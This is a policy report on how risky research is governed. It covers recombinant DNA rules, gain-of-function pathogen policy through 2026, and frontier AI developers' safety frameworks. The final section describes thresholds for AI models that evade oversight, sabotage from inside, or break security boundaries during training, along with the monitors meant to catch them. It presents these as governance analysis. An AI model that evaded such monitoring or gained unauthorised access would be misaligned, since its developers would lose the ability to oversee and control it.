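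Support in Congress faded during 1977 and 1978, and none of the twelve bills became law. Officials had also considered using an existing federal power over communicable disease. They believed it would work legally, but many thought it would set a bad precedent that might lead to the regulation of other activities. When the revised Guidelines came out in December 1978, the health secretary instead told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. Fredrickson saw this as a possible substitute for a new law.

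Two breaches of the Guidelines became public while Congress was debating. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and senators questioned them that November. In December the NIH halted recombinant DNA work in Charles Thomas's laboratory at Harvard Medical School because of missing safety paperwork. Neither breach was known to have harmed anyone.

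Both breaches were procedural, and the NIH certified the San Francisco plasmid later in 1977, but critics could still reasonably ask how many others had gone unnoticed. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, received a heavier penalty after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. He lost NIH grants, the punishment the Guidelines had always provided for.

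### The health secretary changes the committee

Joseph Califano, the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, could intervene without a new law. The NIH belonged to his department, so the revised Guidelines needed the department's clearance. After the NIH published its proposal in July 1978, he had Peter Libassi, the department's chief lawyer, hold another public hearing. Libassi's team and the NIH then reviewed the testimony and 170 letters, and met with environmentalists, drug companies and members of local biosafety committees.

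Califano took over appointing RAC members from the NIH director and broadened the committee's public membership. He also had one committee review both science and policy. Previously, the RAC had usually considered the science before a separate group advised the director on policy. On 29 December 1978, the RAC gained fourteen new members, six of whom were not biologists, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Its new chairman was Ray Thornton, a politician from Arkansas. Paul Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that laymen would not understand the scientific issues, according to the National Library of Medicine.

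Containment levels fell despite Califano's changes. By Fredrickson's account, Califano's review added a few weeks and a little procedure, and it meant that opponents could not complain that nobody had consulted the public.

The record gives little support to Berg's fear, at least for work with K-12. It shows less about how the new members would have voted on a close question, because the committee's 1982 vote against a voluntary code would have gone the same way even if six members had switched sides. The broader membership lasted. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still described the RAC as a public advisory committee, and it advised the health secretary as well as the NIH director.

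### A court stops a field trial

Opponents who could not change the Guidelines challenged individual decisions in court under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The NIH had issued the 1976 Guidelines before completing such a study, because Fredrickson thought a delay would leave laboratories without any rules. The NIH had finished the study by the time a court ruled on the polyoma experiment in March 1978, and the judge found that the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences.

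The NIH was less prepared when it began approving releases into the environment. The 1976 Guidelines had prohibited such releases, but the 1978 revision allowed the director to make exceptions. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant scientists at the University of California, wanted to spray crops with bacteria from which they had removed a gene that helps frost form. The RAC supported their revised plan 19 to 0 in April 1983, and the NIH director approved it. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group run by the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, then sued.

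In May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, blocked the experiment and barred the NIH from approving any other release by institutions that received its funds. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeals court upheld the block on the University of California's experiment until the NIH had properly assessed the environmental risk, but it reversed the wider ban, so the NIH could continue considering other proposals. The judges mainly objected that the agency had barely examined whether the bacteria might spread beyond the test plot.

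The court overruled the approval because the NIH had not done the required analysis, and a unanimous vote by a committee that now included non-biologists could not make up for that. The court did not find the experiment dangerous or say how much spread would be acceptable. In practice, the ruling delayed the trial, which the scientists carried out in April 1987 with a permit from the EPA.

By then, the government had changed who made these decisions. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies according to what a product was for. The FDA would handle drugs and most foods, the Department of Agriculture would handle plants and animal vaccines, and the EPA would handle microbes used as pesticides and for some other purposes. These agencies had statutory powers and could regulate companies that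 took no NIH money. The NIH kept its Guidelines for laboratory research.

The division made the RAC less important outside the laboratory. Under the 1994 Guidelines, an experiment that needed the NIH's approval could generally go ahead without that approval once another federal agency with jurisdiction had approved it. The agencies did not always cooperate well, though. Fredrickson wrote that the EPA had declared it would stop attending their coordinating committee until the committee was reformed.

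### Britain includes outsiders from the start

Britain set up its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in late 1976. Its members included scientists, trade union nominees, management representatives and people appointed to speak for the public. The unions had an interest because laboratory workers would be the first exposed in an accident. In Fredrickson's comparison, the Americans had written a detailed code, while the British set minimum rules and let the rest develop case by case, as in common law. A laboratory described its planned experiment, and GMAG advised on the containment it needed.

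From August 1978 this arrangement also had a legal basis. Regulations under Britain's workplace safety law required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator. The duty applied to companies as well as universities. GMAG still only gave advice, but the Executive's inspectors could order a laboratory to stop unsafe work.

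Neither the American nor the British rules were clearly stricter in 1976. Only the American rules banned some experiments outright, but the British rules relied more on laboratory barriers and less on weakened bacteria, so a researcher with a suitably weakened strain and a modest laboratory might have preferred the American rules.

The British could adjust their requirements more easily, because GMAG could change its advice from one case to the next, whereas the American Guidelines were, in Fredrickson's words, "practically frozen" for two and a half years. In 1979 GMAG also adopted a new way of assigning containment, proposed by Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers of Asilomar. Under the old method, like the American one, containment depended heavily on how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. Under Brenner's method, it depended on how likely the organism was to reach a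 vulnerable part of the body, how likely the foreign gene was to make its product there, and how likely that product was to cause damage.

Multiplying the three estimates gave a rough measure of risk. For example, if the chance of reaching the gut and surviving there is one in a million, the chance of the gene then working is one in a thousand, and the chance of the product causing damage is one in ten, the combined risk is one in ten billion. Researchers got credit for safer designs, because they could lower the figure by choosing a weaker host or a vector that kept the gene inactive. The estimates were still partly guesses, but other experts could see which one they disagreed with.

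Many British experiments moved to lower containment under this method, at about the same time as American ones. The two countries differed more in 1981, when the United States exempted most K-12 work from its Guidelines while British laboratories were still legally required to notify the authorities. In 1984, a new committee advising the health and safety authorities replaced GMAG. Britain was evidently able to relax containment when the evidence improved, despite having outside members on GMAG and a legal duty to notify. However, scientists in each country could also point to looser rules in the other, so better evidence may not be the only reason containment was relaxed.

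### The RAC stops reviewing gene therapy

As worries about laboratory accidents faded, the RAC took on the job of reviewing plans to transfer DNA into people. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* traces this role to *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report in which a presidential ethics commission suggested it. A working group agreed the following year.

Steven Rosenberg, the surgeon who led the first such trial, describes its delays in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. In October 1988 the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, refused to act on a split vote and asked for unanimity. The RAC considered more data and approved the trial that December by 13 votes to 0, with one abstention. Rifkin then sued, arguing that the review had been inadequate. The NIH settled the case, and Rosenberg's team treated the first patient on 22 May 1989.

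Researchers also needed permission from the FDA, which had legal authority over experimental treatments. In July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval of gene-transfer experiments to the FDA. The NIH received 71 written comments on the plan and revised it (NIH, 1996). The NIH kept the RAC, but in 1997 it gave up its own power to approve these trials. The committee could still discuss a trial in public and make recommendations.

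The RAC's role expanded again after a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, then shrank as the treatments became more familiar. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes an Institute of Medicine committee, chaired by Gostin, that advised limiting RAC review to truly novel trials. The NIH adopted that advice in 2016. According to NIH (2019), about 20 per cent of proposals had historically gone to public review, but only 1 per cent met the new criteria. In April 2019 the NIH stopped registering gene therapy trials and ended RAC review of them.

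The FDA decides whether a trial may begin, an institutional review board protects the participants, and a biosafety committee at each site checks containment and accident plans. The NIH argued that its own review duplicated this work and that other kinds of clinical research had no such extra step. That is a strong argument about safety checks, especially when the RAC was reviewing one proposal in a hundred.

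It is weaker on public discussion of ethics. Finch and Gostin point out that the FDA has no power to consider objections based on values, and that local committees have limited capacity to deal with ethical questions. The NIH had meant to preserve a public forum by renaming the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and giving it a wider range of technologies to discuss. In May 2025 its members learned that it would close. At their last meeting, on 29 September, the NIH director promised that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but did not make clear what those would be.

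## Who now decides on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous?

While the RAC's work on gene therapy shrank, the American government built a separate system to oversee experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Such experiments are usually called gain-of-function research, though the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the term properly covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The policy dispute concerns the small part of this research that might help a pathogen spread, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The federal agency paying for such an experiment decides whether it goes ahead, but since July 2026 it may not fund anything that meets the government's definition of dangerous. Federal control of privately funded work is mostly limited to a list of especially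 dangerous agents.

This research was a harder test of self-regulation than recombinant DNA had been. In the 1970s the feared harm was an unlikely side effect, and biologists could reduce the risk further by using a weakened strain of *E. coli*. A virologist who asks whether bird flu could spread between people is studying the ability that would make it dangerous. Some scientists have proposed working with weakened viruses instead, but defenders of the research reply that only gain-of-function experiments can prove that a natural virus could acquire the ability to cause a pandemic. An escaped virus might also spread around the world, so a few years without an accident are less reassuring than they were for the weakened *E. coli*. And the published results could help someone make a weapon even if the virus never left the laboratory.

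### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infected people but often killed those it did. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human cases and 340 deaths by January 2012. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower because nobody was counting mild infections.

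The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government, reviewed the two papers before publication. It had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Its members thought the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits to science and public health.

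In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for publishing one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The revised papers had more information about how well the viruses spread, and the board now thought the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed. But this new evidence explains only part of the reversal. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, who said that there was no good international way to send the withheld details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job.

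In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including those who led the work in both papers, announced a voluntary moratorium. They agreed to pause for 60 days any experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and the pause lasted a year. Public controversy, not an accident, prompted the moratorium, and the researchers decided for themselves what it covered and when it ended. Three of them argued for resuming the experiments because some countries had met the conditions for doing so and others were close.

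In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system for overseeing research open to misuse. According to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the government had still not officially responded when the H5N1 dispute began. In March 2012 the government adopted a policy for federally funded work that covered 15 agents and seven kinds of experimental result. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, added a stricter rule for experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus could evolve naturally and that no safer method would answer the question. Reviewers above the NIH could then block the funding. The rule covered only H5N1, so HHS had to extend it that August after another bird flu, H7N9, killed people in China.

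### The 2014 pause

The next change followed accidents that the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated samples, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found smallpox vials that should have been gone 35 years earlier. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but such mistakes at the country's leading laboratories made it harder to trust assurances that riskier work was safe.

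Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its results were too unpredictable for an accurate assessment.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it believed the pause covered. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

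During the pause, which lasted more than three years, the government held two public symposia, commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor and asked the NSABB for advice. HHS lifted the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. The change came out of this deliberation, without any new accident.

### How definitions decided who was reviewed

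The 2017 framework applied to the pathogen an experiment was expected to produce, whatever the starting organism. HHS had to review a proposal if the resulting pathogen would probably be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt, although the NSABB had wanted reviewers to look at any study that produced such a pathogen.

The word "highly" could exclude many experiments from departmental review. Suppose an experiment might produce a virus that spreads as easily as the one that causes COVID-19 and kills about 1 per cent of people with known infections. A funding agency could reasonably decide that the virus wasn't highly virulent and approve the experiment without a departmental review. The wording adopted in 2024, which covered "moderate to severe disease", would probably require one.

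HHS reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework in seven years. It approved two in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks, funded only the less risky parts of a third, submitted in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. He compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The survey suggests that either the definition was confusing or the framework was missing most of the work it was written for. It doesn't prove that dozens of projects escaped review, because some respondents may have worked at the same institution and others may have misunderstood the definition.

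The best-known dispute concerned a grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers combined parts of different coronaviruses and tested whether the resulting viruses could infect human cells and engineered mice. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but the grant required the researchers to stop and report if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who headed its infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul was using the term for research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci was using it for research that required review under the 2017 framework.

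The NIH has said the viruses in this project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it. Nobody has conclusively established whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or spread naturally from animals. The grant is still useful evidence about oversight because the agency funding the research also decided whether anyone else had to review it.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

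COVID-19 led to rule changes because it showed that an only moderately virulent virus could cause enormous harm, and because the dispute over research in Wuhan put political pressure on the NIH. In 2023 the NSABB recommended a broader definition of the research covered and an end to the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. A law passed in December 2022 had already given the White House science office authority to issue a binding policy for all federally funded research of this kind.

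The resulting policy came out in May 2024 and largely followed the board's advice. But it also dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this requirement the most important of the old criteria. Without it, he argues, a researcher could create a pathogen that would never have threatened anyone and justify the risk by saying the general knowledge gained might someday be useful.

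The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. Trump accused the previous administration of "insufficient levels of oversight" and pointed to COVID-19, but he cited no new experiment or accident. A change of government seems to explain this revision better than new evidence does.

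The replacement took more than a year. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces the 2024 policy, according to ASPR's page of the same name (2026). The definition now covers agents that harm people, animals or plants, and lists seven kinds of result, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist a treatment or changing which species it can infect.

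| Rule | Research covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, 2012 | H5N1 that might become more transmissible in mammals | The researchers |
| HHS framework, 2013 | H5N1, and later H7N9, expected to spread through the air between mammals | Reviewers in HHS, above the NIH |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses expected to become more harmful or transmissible in mammals | White House, with exemptions from agency heads |
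| HHS framework, 2017 | Any pathogen expected to become highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Reviewers in HHS, for projects referred to them |
| Federal policy, 2024 | As in 2017, but including moderate disease | Reviewers in the funding agency's department |
| Federal policy, 2026 | Seven kinds of result that could seriously harm society | Funding agency, after advice from a single federal review body |

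Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven results if significant harm to society could follow. If such a result is only a possibility, the agency may fund the work once the new review body concludes that it falls outside the ban. Research done entirely on computers, such as designing a pathogen, is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern.

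The investigator still makes the first judgement and must attest to it in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the institution's committee of at least five experts assesses the risks and benefits of any experiment that might be covered. The funding agency checks these claims and sends doubtful cases to the review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which investigators say their work isn't covered. The 2017 framework relied on referrals, so these audits could help find projects that should have been reviewed. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

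Much of this system is not yet in place. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance, and institutions have until mid-January to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps all projects flagged as potentially dangerous on hold in the meantime. Some of these projects may turn out to be acceptable, but their investigators have been waiting since May 2025 for a review process to be set up.

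### Research without federal money

The funding ban cannot stop a company from doing the same experiment with its own money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. An institution that receives any federal life sciences funding must report its privately funded dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main funding agency each year. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though not doing so may hurt their chances of getting federal money later.

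Privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main exception is the older Federal Select Agent Program, which requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain listed pathogens and toxins to register and follow security and safety rules, regardless of who funds the work. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

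Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation they needed. In July 2026 the government was still assigning those questions to a working group. Congress could have covered private research in its 2022 law but limited it to federally funded work.

The NIH may also replace its Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader policy covering all biohazards and is open for public comment until 19 October. Institutions would have to give the NIH a written assurance that they will comply, which the NIH would approve for four years at a time (NIH, 2026). But compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding, so the policy would still not bind companies without a grant.

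### Too little review, or too much?

Critics of the older rules think funders and investigators kept risky work away from reviewers. Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, argues that the NIH's leaders made open debate harder by defending the H5N1 experiments in a newspaper before the papers had appeared. He also complains that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis when Fauci wrote in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks. Fauci reasoned that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature, and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it.

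The NIH both funded this research and publicly argued for it, which gave critics good reason to doubt its decisions about what needed review. Its Wuhan decision may still have been a fair reading of the 2017 definition, as Epstein concludes. Supporters of the existing rules could also say that HHS reviewed few projects because few qualified. Outsiders could not easily check this, because HHS did not publish how many projects were referred for review and then withdrawn.

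Other scientists worry more that the definitions cover too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the 2026 policy will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". For example, a researcher might need to know whether a flu virus could evolve to escape a vaccine. The policy expressly allows the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures, but helping a virus evade immunity is one of the seven results that can trigger the ban, so reviewers will have to decide which description fits the work.

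The society's warning is a prediction that nobody can test properly until the review body starts making decisions. Epstein thought the broader 2024 definition would not capture much harmless research, though the new one is broader still. Removing the old exemptions was reasonable, because a pathogen made during vaccine research is no safer if it escapes. Requiring review is much less of a burden than a ban, but the long suspension has affected even projects that might pass review.

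Wain-Hobson welcomed the 2026 policy, but some reformers want to take these decisions away from funding agencies. Funding agencies will set up the new review body, and its members may include government officials. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from the Bush School at Texas A&M University, calls for an agency separate from any part of government that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. The 2026 review body can only make recommendations, but the Risky Research Review Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would create a board whose vote determined whether an agency could fund a high-risk project.

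## What thresholds have AI developers set for their own training runs?

Frontier AI developers have written their own limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most limits in the leading frameworks restrict release or require better protection of model weights. Of the three largest developers, OpenAI goes furthest in limiting training itself, promising in its framework to halt development if a model reaches certain abilities.

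### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, High means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical means it fully automates AI research. One sign of this would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

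Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third covers models with so much access inside a company or government that sabotage could raise the odds of a later catastrophe, and the fourth covers models that could automate research in fields such as AI. Cyberattacks have no separate threshold. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. It also lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, but does not promise to follow that second list if its rivals do not.

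Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a way the company has foreseen. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Lower "tracked" levels cover weapons and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model reaches the misalignment level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

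| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
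| Main tests | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then deeper studies | No fixed tests; a written argument in a risk report every three to six months | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds |
| Limit on training | Halt at Critical; secure the weights at High | Delay in two competitive situations | Secure the weights |
| Limit on internal use | Safeguards before large-scale use at High in cyber | Public reporting on monitoring and risk | Review of high-risk uses at the research and misalignment levels |
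| Limit on release | Safeguards against misuse at High in weapons and cyber | Current protections against weapons misuse, or better | Review of the remaining risk at every level |
| Final decision | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| If a rival is less careful | May lower safeguards on three conditions | Promises of delay may not apply | May count rivals' models when judging added risk |

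### Which limits apply during training

Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the High capability threshold can keep training. The company must protect the weights during development, but safeguards against misuse don't have to be in place until release. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, since a model skilled at hacking could get past the barriers and monitoring around it. OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that reaches High in self-improvement.

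Only Google DeepMind's security requirement covers a training run in progress. The company considers further development acceptable if it protects the model's weights to a recommended level, or if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. For a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost, it recommends a much higher level of security but adds that the whole industry must adopt it. Its safeguards against misuse apply to external release, "not internal deployment or further development". At the research and misalignment levels, it must also review high-risk internal uses.

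Anthropic's only promises to delay training depend on its threshold for automated research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years of progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If better algorithms and more computation together normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (nine times nine) as effective. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress must speed up, so the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

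Once a model meets the threshold, or is about to, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

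Neither promise applies if even one competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. If it goes ahead and relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the risk report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board's members. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

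Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. This is a serious argument, but it makes Anthropic's commitment weakest when competition is closest, which is also when the company will be under the most pressure to continue.

### OpenAI's rule on Critical capabilities

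OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. A separate clause requires those safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Read together, these clauses mean that OpenAI must both write a standard and meet it before restarting a run. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the standard.

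The rule also depends on testing the model early enough. OpenAI routinely tests models before deployment, and it tests a snapshot during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk that early. If a forecast underestimates the risk, a model could pass the Critical threshold mid-run without anyone checking.

OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Some Astra training met new security standards, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer computers.

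OpenAI stopped some work but not all of it. The framework does not clearly state whether that was enough. It requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, which supports continuing under tighter security. But a cautious reader could argue that if OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached Critical, it should treat the model as Critical and halt all work.

OpenAI has also added limits based on what a model does during training. Help Net Security reports that automated monitors look for activity such as unauthorised access or data theft, and that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These limits can catch a misbehaving model that is too weak to reach a capability threshold, but they may miss a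 very capable model that has behaved well so far. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

More rules for training may follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal the company had not yet reached. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 November that it trains models without an internet connection, stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can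 cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

Meta's rule is the most similar to OpenAI's. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of several catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Deciding whether a model would make a specific disaster possible requires more judgement about the outside world than testing the model's skills does.

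xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses numbers instead. It aims for a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such figures easily. But they concern release, and they measure how a model behaves, not what it could do if someone removed its training to refuse.

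### Applying the cyber threshold

None of the three main frameworks contains a pass mark like Larkfield's 60 break-ins out of 100. OpenAI sets scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but doesn't include them in its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment".

Take OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It can also reach it by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. A tester has to settle several things that the wording leaves open:

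- which systems are critical, and how well defended they must be to count as hardened
- how many make "many"
- whether the model needs a working attack at every level of severity on each system, or only across the whole set
- whether help with setting up the test counts as human intervention
- how much time and computation to give the model

The tester also cannot attack a working power station, so "real-world" has to mean a copy of one.

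Suppose a model spends a week on copies of 20 widely used products and builds working attacks on six of them. Most of the flaws are moderate, but one is of the highest severity. An engineer restarted the model twice after its computer crashed. Two careful testers could reasonably interpret the threshold's wording differently. One concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, because six hardened products are plenty for an attacker and restarting a computer takes no hacking skill. The other concludes that it has not, because the model failed on 14 products and found only one flaw of the highest severity.

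Under OpenAI's testing rules, testers should use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. That favours the tester who found that the model had crossed the threshold, since more time might have produced more attacks. But it doesn't establish how many attacks would be enough to cross it.

Google DeepMind's cyber level is even harder to test directly. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two testers could agree on every test score and still disagree about the expected harm, so the level is partly a risk threshold, though Google DeepMind treats it as a capability level.

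### Applying the biological threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means the tester must compare the model with a baseline of tools available in 2021, which excludes most of today's chatbots.

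A tester could approximate this with a trial using harmless materials. Suppose 20 novices work with the model and 20 with only 2021 tools, and seven in the first group and three in the second complete the task. The measured gain is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 13 points. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 46.

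One tester might call the assistance meaningful because the success rate more than doubled. A colleague might reply that the difference could be due to chance, and that completing a harmless exercise doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. A larger trial would help rule out chance, but it would still only measure performance on the harmless exercise. OpenAI's stated practice is cautious, because it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds similar ambiguity in what is required once a model reaches High, calling the standard for safeguards "super vague".

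The same trial could lead to a different conclusion under Anthropic's policy. Its most similar threshold also covers people with basic technical training, but a model crosses it only by helping them both obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped novices make a small quantity of a known poison might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

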